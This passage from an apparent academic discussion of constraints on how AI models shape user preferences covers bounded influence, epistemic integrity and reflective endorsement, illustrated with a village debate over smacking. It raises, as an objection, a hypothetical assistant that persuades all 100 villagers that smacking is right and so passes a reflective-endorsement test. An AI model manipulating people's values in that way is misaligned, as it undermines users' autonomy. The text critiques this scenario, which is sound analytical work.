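- **Epistemic integrity:** it should not make her factual beliefs less accurate.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty:** when it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

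For bounded influence, they compare her expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. At every step the distance must satisfy

$$d\bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\bigr)\leq\delta_{\max}$$

and the total over time must also stay within a budget.

In the village, whether the budget applies depends on which of a parent's attitudes are preferences. If her approval of smacking is an estimate of what her neighbours think, it belongs in $b_t$, and the assistant can correct it without using the budget. If she has internalised the rule, her approval belongs in $\theta_t$, and telling her what her neighbours think may count as influence that the system has to limit. Designers would have to determine how far the motive-plus-belief claim is true of her before applying the limit.

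A serious objection to reflective endorsement is that Kanwal and Tran judge the outcome by the preferences a person has at the end, which the system has helped to form. An assistant that persuaded all 100 villagers that smacking is right would pass this test, because everyone would look back with approval. Epistemic integrity would not rule this out if the assistant used no false facts, since that limit does not cover moral disagreement. Bounded influence might, but only with a suitable baseline, and Kanwal and Tran leave that choice open. They concede that using no intervention as the baseline works badly where existing preferences already involve harm such as discrimination.

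Designers could also require a change to be acceptable under the villagers' starting preferences. That would rule out the persuasion, because 80 of the villagers would have objected to it. But people could then use their old values to block any later change they could not yet appreciate, which would bring back the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues warn about.
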